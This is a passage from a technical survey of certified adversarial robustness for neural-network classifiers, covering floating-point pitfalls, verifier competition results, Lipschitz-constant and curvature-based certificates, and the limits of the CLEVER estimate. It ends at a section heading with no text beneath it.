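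The rounding error can be large. The expression max(0, t + 10⁸) − 10⁸ equals t for every t above −10⁸, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so the computed result for t = 1 is 0. If a network passed its margin through such a neuron, an exact verifier would certify every radius below 0.5 around the input a, even though the implemented network would assign class B to a itself.

Counterexamples have the opposite problem, because a tool may report an input that is only nearly in another class. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, accepted small violations of the constraints. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem being solved and that two contradictory verdicts could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers checked the inputs without tolerance and recomputed the outputs with a fixed version of the same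 software. A counterexample whose output missed the constraints by at most 0.0001 still earned full points, but it could not refute another tool's proof.

The effect of such a tolerance on the radius depends on the slope of the margin. At a, where the slope is 2, a tolerance of 0.0001 shifts the boundary by 0.00005. With a slope of 0.001, it would shift the boundary by 0.1.

A certified radius can account for rounding errors. If the computed margin differs from the exact one by at most e everywhere in the ball, proving that the exact margin exceeds e throughout the ball guarantees that the computed margin is positive. At a, this reduces the radius from 0.5 to (1 − e)/2. PyRAT's developers state that the tool accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU. The same weights can give different outputs on other hardware or with another order of additions, so e must bound the error on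 the system that will run the network.

### What verifiers reach in 2025 and 2026

The VNN-COMP competition gives the best overview of the current scale of neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the 2025 edition ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 separate questions. In both years, teams could choose a machine with one GPU or one with 64 virtual processors, and the winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

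| Benchmark in 2026 | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| CIFAR-100 networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| TinyImageNet network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 min |

Tools attempted these sizes but did not always succeed at them. The VGG-16 questions range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and success on the easy ones is little evidence that a tool can handle full l∞ balls. For the transformers, the proposers removed images on which an attack succeeded or a simple relaxation gave a proof, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong verdict and earns 10 for a correct one, which discourages guessing.

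Each question concerns one fixed perturbation set, so finding r* with an error of at most 1/500 of an initial upper bound takes about nine questions. At 100 seconds each, that is up to 15 minutes per image.

Verifying similar inputs together can save time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. It analyses each ball separately up to an intermediate layer, then merges balls with similar patterns of active neurons and tries to prove them safe together. If the proof fails, it singles out one suspicious ball and continues with the rest. Merging at the input would be much less effective, because even the closest pair of MNIST test images is 0.33 apart in l∞.

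On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying the balls one by one. At best, it reduced the total time from 24 hours to 6. Verification still takes exponential time in the worst case.

How a network was trained can matter more than its size. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared pairs of convolutional networks with the same seven-layer architecture in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They trained the "teacher" on adversarial examples and the "student" on the teacher's outputs, with an additional penalty on interval bounds for the student. They ran α,β-CROWN on the networks at a fixed l∞ radius. The table gives percentages of test images, and the last column is the share that neither the attack nor the verifier settled.

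| Dataset and δ | Teacher withstands attack | Student withstands attack | Student proved robust | Student undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83 | 94.64 | 93.98 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 2.95 |

α,β-CROWN could not prove the teachers robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image, and Melis and colleagues report the teachers' certified accuracy as roughly zero. Ten images are too few for a precise estimate, since a true rate of up to about 26% would still be plausible if they were a random sample. The difference from the students is still very large. The teachers' radii may be as large as the students', but the verifier cannot prove it.

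Making the proofs easier lowered accuracy on unchanged images. On CIFAR-10, the student scored 79.21% against the teacher's 88.67% at δ = 2/255, and 53.69% against 73.55% at δ = 8/255.

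## Lipschitz constants and the radius they guarantee

Exact verification can take minutes per input. A Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on r*(x) with a single division. Let L be a number that bounds how fast the margin changes, so that |g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′. If g(x) > 0, then

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L·‖x′ − x‖,

and the right-hand side is positive whenever ‖x′ − x‖ < g(x)/L. The label therefore cannot change within this distance. The same argument with the signs reversed works for negative g, so

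r*(x) ≥ |g(x)|/L.

For a linear margin, L is the dual norm of the weights, and the bound equals the exact radius |g|/‖w‖_q. For other margins, the bound can be smaller than the exact radius, because the margin may not fall at the steepest possible rate all the way to the boundary. Overestimating L shrinks the certified radius but leaves it valid, while underestimating L may make the radius invalid.

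In the example network, f is steepest in the right quarter of the plane, where its gradient is (2, 0), so L = 2 in the l2 norm. At a = (1, 0), the margin of 1 guarantees a radius of 0.5, which is exact. At b = (0.2, 1), the margin of 0.2 guarantees a radius of only 0.1, while the true radius is 0.141. The guarantee is smaller because L overstates the slope near b, where the gradient is (1, 1) and has length √2.

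### Several classes

With one constant L for all logits, the label is safe within δ if the margin exceeds 2Lδ. If each logit F_k has its own constant L_k, the sum L_j + L_i replaces 2L for the predicted class j and a rival i, so

r*(x) ≥ the smallest value of (F_j(x) − F_i(x))/(L_j + L_i) over all rivals i.

This bound assumes that the winning score falls and the rival score rises at their maximum rates at the same time. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) bounds the difference F_j − F_i directly. The gradient of this difference is ∇F_j − ∇F_i, and the norm of a difference is at most the sum of the norms. Its Lipschitz constant L_ji is therefore at most L_j + L_i, so dividing by L_ji instead gives a radius at least as large.

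The gain is greatest when logits rise and fall together. Adding 3·x1 to both logits of the example network changes no prediction and leaves the pairwise constant in l∞ at 2. But the separate constants become 5 for class A and 3 for class B, which lowers the certificate at a from 0.5 to 0.125.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give two multi-class versions for the l2 norm. The simpler one uses a constant L_F for the whole vector of logits and certifies the radius

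margin/(√2·L_F).

The factor √2 is the length of the vector (1, −1), whose inner product with a pair of logits is their difference. The other version uses the last layer's weights. If w_j and w_i are the weight vectors of two classes and L_h is a Lipschitz constant for all the earlier layers, then L_h·‖w_j − w_i‖₂ bounds the pairwise constant. In the example network, L_F = 2, so the simpler version certifies a radius of only 0.354 at the point a. The other version multiplies L_h = √2 by ‖(1, 1)‖₂ = √2 to get 2, which certifies the full 0.5.

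The last-layer version needs only one L_h for all pairs of classes. Bounding every pair separately through the whole network requires 45 bounds for 10 classes and 19,900 for 200. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) lists the computation this takes as a limitation for training very deep networks or networks with many classes.

### Local constants

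A certificate at x does not need a bound on the slope everywhere. Hein and Andriushchenko take a ball of radius R around x and use L(R), the Lipschitz constant within that ball. The argument then only covers points in the ball, so the certified radius cannot exceed R. A small ball has a small constant but a low cap, and a large ball has the opposite problem. They therefore choose the best R:

r*(x) ≥ the maximum over R of min(|g(x)|/L(R), R).

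Their proof integrates the gradient along the line from x to x′, so it requires a differentiable network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to ReLU networks by using one-sided directional derivatives, which exist even at points where the network is not differentiable.

At b, every l2 ball of radius up to 0.566 lies inside the upper quarter, where the Lipschitz constant is √2. The certificate is therefore 0.2/√2 = 0.141, which equals the exact radius. The table compares the certificates at three inputs. The "layer product" column uses the product of layer norms explained below.

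| Input and norm | Layer product | True global constant | Local constant | r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, l2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b, l2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| (−1, 0), l2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| a, l∞ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b, l∞ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 0), l∞ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Even the local constant gives only half the true radius at (−1, 0). The shortest l2 path from this point to the boundary ends at (0, 1), and f is flat along its first half. The certificate applies the slope of the second half to the entire path.

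The weaker condition of Lipschitz robustness at x is enough for the argument. At (−1, 0), this condition holds in l∞ with δ = 1 and L = 1, which gives the exact radius of 1. But finding the smallest such L is about as hard as verifying the ball directly.

For networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko derive an explicit upper bound on the local constant. Their local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. The same technique works for deeper networks in principle, but the computation grows rapidly because it has to treat almost every path through the network separately.

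### Products of layer norms

The simplest way to obtain L is to multiply the constants of the layers. If one layer stretches changes by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁·L₂. ReLU has a constant of 1, and biases have no effect. For a linear layer with matrix W, the constant is the operator norm of W:

- in l∞, the largest sum of absolute values in a row;
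- in l1, the largest sum of absolute values in a column;
- in l2, the largest singular value, also known as the spectral norm.

In the example network, every row of the first matrix and the single row of the second have an absolute sum of 2. The product in l∞ is therefore 4, although the true constant is 2, and using the product halves the certificate at a to 0.25. The product is too large because the two layers reach their limits for different changes. The first layer doubles a change of (δ, δ), but that change moves only one hidden neuron, and the second layer reaches its limit of 2 only when both hidden neurons move equally. In l1 and l2, the product happens to equal the true constant of 2.

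Other building blocks have similar rules. Tsuzuku and colleagues use L₁ + L₂ for the sum of two functions and √(L₁² + L₂²) for their concatenation in the l2 norm. They treat batch normalisation as a linear layer because, after training, it rescales each feature by a fixed factor.

The power method is the usual way to estimate the spectral norm of W. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose and rescales the result. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early can make L too small and invalidate the certificate. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove an error bound for the method, but with a single random start they guarantee only about a 20% probability that the bound holds. This probability approaches 1 exponentially with the number of starts.

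They also measured where the looseness comes from in a convolutional network with ordinary training. They compared the certified radius with the distance at which an attack succeeded and split the gap into three factors:

- 39.9 between the computed bound on L and their estimate of the true global constant;
- 1.13 between the global and the local constant;
- 1.82 between the certificate from the local constant and the successful attack.

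The method of computing L caused almost all of the loss, and using a global constant instead of a local one caused very little. The constants in this comparison are the largest gradients found by a search, so the true constants may be larger and the loss caused by the method smaller.

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) extends the layer-by-layer bound to any automatically differentiable function. Its refinement for fully connected networks, SeqLip, is up to 8 times tighter. The paper's bounds for large image classifiers such as AlexNet are still extremely large, and it leaves open whether the true constants are that large.

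### Semidefinite bounds and exact computation

Analyzing several layers together gives tighter bounds. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is W⁽²⁾·diag(s)·W⁽¹⁾, where the vector s has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The largest norm of this product over all choices of s is an upper bound on L. In the example network, the four choices of s give the gradients (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). Under l∞ the dual norm is l1, and the largest l1 norm of these gradients is 2, which equals the exact Lipschitz constant.

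With n neurons there are 2ⁿ patterns, too many to list. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) describes an earlier method that avoids listing them. The l1 norm of a vector is its largest inner product with a vector t of entries 1 and −1, so the method has to maximise a quadratic expression in the pattern s and the vector t. A semidefinite relaxation replaces the products of these unknowns with the entries of a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. The relaxed problem can be solved in polynomial time, and its maximum is at least as large as that of the original problem, so the bound remains valid.

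This method can still overestimate L, because it includes patterns that no input produces. For example, the function max(0, t − 1) − max(0, −t − 1) is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 elsewhere, so L = 1. Its two neurons are never active together, but the method includes the pattern in which both are active, which gives a bound of 2.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, search only the patterns that occur in a chosen region. Their method, LipMIP, describes each ReLU with a 0–1 variable, as in the direct minimisation of r*. It encodes backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of the gradient, in the same way, and a solver then maximises the gradient's norm. This gives exact Lipschitz constants for the l1 and l∞ norms.

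LipMIP requires a network in general position, which rules out certain coincidences between neurons. For example, max(0, t) − max(0, −t) equals t, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but both neurons switch at t = 0. A calculation that treats both as active there would give a slope of 2.

LipMIP takes exponential time in the worst case, though usually much less in practice. Virmaux and Scaman prove that computing L exactly is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the local constant with a non-trivial guarantee, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Fast methods can still compute valid upper bounds, but they can't guarantee that the bounds are close to the true constant. Two surveys, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*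 (2026), repeat both hardness results and present LipMIP as an exact method for ReLU networks.

### Attention on unbounded inputs

Not every network has a finite L. Dot-product attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input, grows steeper without limit, like the square function.

The input to an attention layer is a list of vectors, called tokens. For each token, the layer computes its inner products with all the tokens, turns them into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the tokens. (Real layers also multiply the tokens by learned matrices and scale the inner products.)

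Consider three tokens with one coordinate each: u, s and −s. At u = 0, all inner products for the first token are 0, so the three weights are equal and the output is 0. A small positive u moves weight from −s to s, and the output becomes approximately

u·(1 + 2s²)/3.

The slope is 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. No single L bounds the slope for every s, so a global certificate over all inputs is impossible.

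The constant is finite if the tokens cannot exceed some size B, because the slope is continuous and so has a maximum on a closed, bounded set. The example shows that this maximum is at least (1 + 2B²)/3, so it grows at least as fast as B². A transformer for images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can therefore have a finite constant on valid images. However, bounding that constant by multiplying layer constants requires a limit on token size at every attention layer.

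Layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard spread, provides such a limit but can be steep. It divides by the square root of the sum of the token's variance and a small constant. If that constant is 0.00001, the slope reaches about 316 for tokens with almost no variance.

### The case against global constants

Hein and Andriushchenko object to global constants even when they are finite. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them. The global constant would then reflect only the sharp transitions and give poor certificates elsewhere.

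Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, build a definition on the same objection. A network F is α-robust over a set R of inputs, with radius r, if

‖F(x + v) − F(x)‖ ≤ α·‖v‖ for every x in R and every v with ‖v‖ < r.

This is Lipschitz robustness with L = α, required at every point of R, which is usually the training set. It limits changes near the training examples but allows sharp transitions further away. For example, if F is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and R contains only −10 and 10, an α of about 0.0013 is enough for r = 5, while the sigmoid's global constant is 0.25. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the class of the closest training example, achieves α = 0 for r up to half the smallest distance between examples of different classes, although its global constant is infinite because its output jumps.

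Lassance and colleagues also consider a network that outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If two images of different classes are a distance d apart, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 1/d. On their datasets, they find that a network with a constant below about 4 in l∞ could not reach zero training error.

This argument shows that a fixed limit on L can be too strict, but not that global certificates must be weak. The certificate depends only on the ratio |g|/L, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by 10. Suppose two points at distance d have margins of 1 and −1, and the margin changes evenly between them. Then L is 2/d, which is large when the points are close, but each point still gets a certified radius of d/2. No classifier that gives the two points different labels could give both a larger radius.

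The experiments by Lassance and colleagues are also hard to interpret. They acknowledge that the networks came from different papers and had different architectures. They also estimated α from random noise, which tends to miss the worst directions. A network with a strict global limit misclassified 20.9% of unchanged CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 11.9% for an ordinary network and 12.8% for an adversarially trained one. On corrupted images, the error rates were 28.5%, 31.6% and 18.8%, respectively.

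Despite the title of their paper, Huster and colleagues prove that good global constants exist for any dataset in which examples of different classes are more than a distance c apart. Their function equals 1 at the examples of one class and −1 at those of the other, and it moves linearly to 0 at distance c/2 from each example. Its Lipschitz constant is 2/c, and its certified radius is c/2 at every example. They report that 95% of MNIST images are at an l2 distance of at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class. For CIFAR-10, the distance is 4.58. Radii of about 2.0 and 2.3 are therefore possible for these images.

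The objection from Huster and colleagues concerns the product of layer norms. The absolute value |t| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the usual ReLU network for it, max(0, t) + max(0, −t), has a product of 2 in l∞. They prove that no ReLU network for |t|, whatever its depth, has a smaller product. For any network with a product of k, the sizes of the changes in slope along any straight line through the input space, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends, add up to at most 2k. For |t|, the slope changes by 2 and each end contributes 1, so k must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine turns still has a constant of 1, but any ReLU network for it has a product of at least 10.

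They add that this limit also applies to l2 because the spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds its l∞ norm. That inequality does not hold in general, since a column with two entries of 1 has an l∞ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of about 1.41.

In their MNIST experiments, penalising the product during training enlarged the certified radii up to a point, after which a stronger penalty only reduced accuracy. Adding layers helped little. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, which suggests that the networks failed to fit the data under the penalty rather than overfitting it.

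### Leino and colleagues' reply

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove that a global constant can in principle certify everything that local constants can. By their Theorem 3, if local constants certify a two-class network f at radius δ on every point of a finite set S, then there is a classifier h that makes the same predictions on S and whose global constant certifies every point of S at the same radius.

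The proof has four steps:

1. Points of S with different labels are more than 2δ apart. Otherwise the midpoint between them would lie within δ of both and would need both labels.
2. Divide the space into Voronoi cells, each consisting of the inputs closer to one point of S than to any other. Let B be the set of walls between cells whose points have different labels.
3. Define h(x) as the distance from x to B divided by δ, with a plus or minus sign for the label of the cell. A distance to a set never changes faster than x moves. A line between opposite sides crosses B, so it is at least as long as the two distances to B combined. The global constant of h is therefore at most 1/δ.
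4. A point on a wall in B is equally far from two points of S that are more than 2δ apart, so it is more than δ from each of them. The other points of S are no closer. Every point p of S is therefore more than δ from B, so |h(p)| > 1, and the certificate |h(p)|/(1/δ) exceeds δ.

For instance, let S contain a, b and (−1, 0), with the l2 norm and δ = 0.12. The local constants of the example network certify all three points at radius δ, but the global constant of 2 only certifies b up to a radius of 0.1. In the new classifier, the decision boundary nearest to b is halfway towards (−1, 0), and b has a certified radius of 0.78. But the theorem only guarantees that the new classifier keeps the original labels on S. The new classifier assigns (0.1, −0.5) to class A because a is the nearest point of S, while the original network assigns it to class B.

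The theorem answers the objection that sharp transitions weaken global certificates, because a classifier can spread each transition over the space between the classes. It does not show that training will produce such a classifier, or that the classifier would work on new inputs. Leino and colleagues acknowledge the first limit, and Huster and colleagues had already warned that their similar construction probably generalises poorly.

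### Networks trained for a small constant

During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·L_F to every logit except that of the true class, where c is the desired radius. The true class then keeps the highest logit only if its original margin is large enough to certify that radius. Leino and colleagues instead add to each rival class's logit the largest possible change, within the radius, in the gap between that class and the predicted one. Their network abstains if any rival's logit then reaches that of the predicted class. Both methods use the product of spectral norms, so unnecessarily large norms increase the training loss.

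The table gives 2021 results from Leino and colleagues as percentages of test images. The last column is for BCP, an earlier method that trains and certifies with local constants.

| Dataset and l2 radius | Correct without change | Correct under attack | Certified | Certified by BCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 84.7 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
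| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 | 20.1 |

This is good evidence that a global constant need not be a disadvantage in practice. But the two methods also differ in other ways, and the training procedure matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, Tsuzuku and colleagues' method, which also uses a global constant, certified only 38.1%. Two other methods, BCOP and Cayley, make the layers orthogonal, so each layer preserves lengths and has a spectral norm of exactly 1. They certified 58.7% and 59.1%, although the set-ups were not identical.

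The radius of 36/255, or 0.141, is small. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.0025, less than one step of an 8-bit pixel. A radius about 16 times larger is possible for 95% of the images, according to Huster and colleagues' existence result.

Part of the gap comes from the bound on L. Leino and colleagues searched their trained networks for steep slopes and found slopes of 83% of the computed bound on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. If the slope found on CIFAR-10 were the true global constant, using it would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. Near the test images, the steepest slopes they found averaged only 6–35% of the global bound, so local constants could raise certified accuracy further. In the classifier that Theorem 3 constructs, the local and global constants are equal.

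The choice of activation function also matters, and it partly answers Huster and colleagues' objection. Leino and colleagues obtained their best results with MinMax, which takes two neurons and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. Given t and −t, it returns |t| and −|t|, and the next layer selects the first. Every step has an l∞ norm of 1, so the product is 1 and the bound for |t| is exact.

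The main advantage of a global constant is speed. It is fixed after training, so certifying a new input takes little more than one run of the network. Leino and colleagues certified the entire CIFAR-10 test set in under half a second, more than 14 times faster than BCP. For l∞, they found the product of layer norms too loose, and other methods, such as interval bounds, are more common.

### Estimating the constant by sampling

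For large networks without special training, Weng and colleagues estimate the local constant instead of bounding it. Their CLEVER score takes random points in a ball around x, computes the gradient of the margin at each, and extrapolates from the largest gradients to the maximum over the ball. In their experiments, it works as follows for one rival class:

1. Draw 500 batches of 1,024 points from a ball of radius R = 5.
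2. Record the largest gradient norm in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. Extreme value theory provides three possible limiting shapes for the maximum of many samples, and this one has a finite upper end.
4. Use the upper end as the estimate of L, and report the smaller of g(x)/L and R.

The distribution fitted almost all of the examples well according to a standard statistical test. The method needs 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class, but it works on networks such as ResNet-50, which were far too large for the exact methods of the time.

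The scores are not certificates, even on ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the l2 score exceeded the distance to an adversarial example, and therefore r*, for up to 4% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50 and up to 25% on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small on Inception-v3. It was larger on one small CIFAR-10 network, where the l2 score against the easiest rival class averaged 0.599, but an attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.262.

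*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that the error can be arbitrarily large. Goodfellow places a staircase function before the network that rounds every input up to a multiple of 1/255. The rounding hardly affects the predictions, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The sampled gradients are then all zero, so CLEVER treats the network as constant. In the example network, the score at a would be the maximum of 5, while the true radius is still about 0.5.

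CLEVER assumes a Lipschitz function, but a staircase function has jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp to make L finite. In the two-dimensional example, if the ramps cover one part in 100 million of each coordinate's range, the chance that any of 512,000 samples lands on a ramp is only about 1%. The true Lipschitz constant is then about 200 million, so the certified radius |g|/L is valid but too small to be useful, while CLEVER still gives a radius of 5.

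Similar failures can happen by accident. Computers round numbers to finite precision, so the functions they compute change in small steps, and the gradient of a sigmoid neuron with a very large input can round to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a high score can result from either a robust network or a failed estimate.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) respond by replacing the staircase with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, while keeping it when computing outputs. They test this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. The method helps if the user knows which part of the network hides the gradient, but the result is still only an estimate.

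## Smoothness, curvature and averaging over noise

The word "smooth" has three meanings in work on robustness:

- The output changes little when the input does, so the function has a small Lipschitz constant L.
- The gradient changes slowly. For some moderate number M, ‖∇g(x′) − ∇g(x)‖ ≤ M·‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′. Such a function has a Lipschitz gradient, and some papers call M its curvature constant.
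- The function is an average over random noise added to the input. Papers on randomised smoothing call the result a smoothed classifier.

A small L does not imply a small M. The example network has L = 2 in the l2 norm, but its gradient jumps from (1, 1) to (2, 0) at the crease between the upper and right quarters. The jump stays the same size no matter how short the step across the crease is, so no finite M exists. The same is true of every ReLU network with a crease. Functions without creases can also have a large M. For example, 0.01·sin(100t) has L = 1 but M = 100.

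Nor does a small M imply a small L. The function 1000·t has M = 0 and L = 1000, and t² has M = 2 but no finite L on the whole line. (The curvature κ in the random-subspace theorem is a different quantity, because it describes how the decision boundary bends.)

### The second-order certificate

The certificate g/L assumes that the margin falls at the steepest possible rate all the way from x. If the margin has a Lipschitz gradient, one can start from the actual slope at x and limit how quickly it gets steeper. Let v be a change of l2 length r. Integrating the gradient along the line from x to x + v gives

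g(x + v) = g(x) + ⟨∇g(x), v⟩ + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇g(x + tv) − ∇g(x), v⟩ dt.

The second term is at least −‖∇g(x)‖·r. At a fraction t of the way, the gradient has changed by at most M·t·r, so the integral is at least −∫₀¹ M·t·r² dt = −Mr²/2. The label of an input with a positive margin therefore holds while

‖∇g(x)‖·r + M·r²/2 < g(x).

Solving the quadratic equation gives the certified radius

(√(‖∇g(x)‖² + 2·M·g(x)) − ‖∇g(x)‖)/M.

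If g, ‖∇g‖ and M are all 1, the radius is √3 − 1 = 0.732. The same three numbers also give a local Lipschitz constant. Within distance R of x, the gradient has length at most 1 + R, so Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate is the smaller of 1/(1 + R) and R. The best choice of R is 0.618, which is also the certified radius. The second-order certificate is larger because it accounts for the slope increasing gradually along the path, while the Lipschitz certificate applies the final slope to the entire path.

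In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) give this closed form for several classes, taking the minimum over all rival classes, and for any lp norm, measuring the gradient in the dual norm. The proof only compares the gradient at x with gradients elsewhere, so M can be what they call an anchored constant, with one of the two points fixed at x, as in Lipschitz robustness. For tanh, the anchored Lipschitz constant at 2 is below 0.582, while the global constant is 1.

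To apply the certificate to the example network, we first replace each ReLU with the softplus function ln(1 + e^(10t))/10, which has no corner and exceeds max(0, t) by at most 0.07. The resulting network has M = 5 and still has L = 2.

| Input | Margin | ‖∇g‖ | Radius from g/L | Second-order radius | r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.20 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
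| (−1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.41 |

The second-order radius is better at points where the network is less steep than at its steepest point. Entesari and colleagues' condition for this simplifies to M ≤ 2L(L − ‖∇g‖)/g when L is the global constant. The right-hand side is about 12 at b and 8 at (−1, 0), but almost 0 at a, where the gradient has its maximum norm.

The certificate is also sensitive to changes that hardly affect the outputs. Replacing 10 with 100 in the softplus brings the function closer to the original network but raises M to 50, and the second-order radius at b drops to 0.066.

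A bound on downward bending is enough, because upward bending only increases the margin. Both versions of f are convex, so they never fall below their tangent planes, and the curvature term disappears for inputs in class A. This leaves the linear formula g/‖∇g‖. Networks with several layers are rarely convex, so they usually need a bound on M. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) notes that Lipschitz bounds apply to ReLU networks, while bounds that combine gradient and curvature require a continuous gradient.

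### Singla and Feizi's method and its successors

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, introduced certificates of this kind for deep networks. They bound the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the margin, between a negative number m and a positive number M. Instead of using a closed formula, they minimise

½·‖x′ − x‖² + η·g(x′)

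over all x′, for a chosen number η. On the decision boundary, the second term is zero, so the minimum is never larger than half the squared distance to the boundary. Every η therefore gives a valid lower bound on r*. The first term adds 1 to every eigenvalue, which makes the whole expression convex for η between −1/M and −1/m. Ordinary convex optimisation can then find the minimum and the best η. If the minimising point lies exactly on the boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example and the certificate equals r*.

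The Hessian bound multiplies norms layer by layer, so it becomes loose in deep networks. On MNIST networks with sigmoid activations and ordinary training, the average certificate was 0.485 with two layers but only 0.005 with four. Singla and Feizi therefore added the bound to the training loss as a penalty. With a small penalty, the four-layer average rose to 1.05 and accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.4%. CROWN, a linear bound propagation method, gave averages of 0.20 and 0.41 on the same two networks. With stronger penalties, the method found provably closest adversarial examples for 44% of images on the two-layer network and 20% on the four-layer network.

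At an l2 radius of 1.58, Singla and Feizi's best two-layer network certified 69.8% of MNIST images, compared with 45.0% for the best network trained with the competing methods. For four layers, the figures were 53.2% and 44.7%. These percentages may be too high because, by default, Singla and Feizi computed certificates only against the class with the second-largest logit, and another class can have a lower logit but a closer boundary. Leino and colleagues later used a global Lipschitz constant to certify 62.8% at this radius against all classes.

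Entesari and colleagues extended the curvature bound to convolutional and residual networks. They also dropped the requirement of a second derivative, since a Lipschitz gradient is enough. Their example is the exponential linear unit, which equals z for positive z and α(e^z − 1) for negative z. Its gradient is Lipschitz only for α = 1, because for other values the slope jumps at 0. On CIFAR-10, they added their curvature penalty to a network whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Certified accuracy rose from 45.0% to 46.6% at a radius of 36/255 and from 26.5% to 31.6% at 108/255, while accuracy on unchanged images fell from 57.2% to 53.2%.

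The same inequality can prove that an adversarial example exists. Moving a distance r against the gradient lowers the margin to at most g − ‖∇g‖·r + Mr²/2, and if this bound is negative, the label has changed. On one CIFAR-10 network, such proofs and the certificates together showed that the accuracy under changes of up to 36/255 was between 47.16% and 49.74%, but an ordinary gradient attack gave a tighter upper bound of 48.46%.

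Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, go one derivative further. They use the Hessian at x and a constant K that limits how fast the Hessian changes. The label then holds while

‖∇g‖·r + λ·r²/2 + K·r³/6 < g,

where λ is the strongest downward bending at x, or 0 if there is none. With g = ‖∇g‖ = K = 1 and λ = 0, the radius is 0.885. They prove that the additional term helps when r is at most 3(M − λ)/K. Outside that range it can hurt, so they compute the bounds of all three orders and keep the best. K again comes from a layer-by-layer calculation, so depth is likely to remain a problem.

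### What curvature regularisation changes

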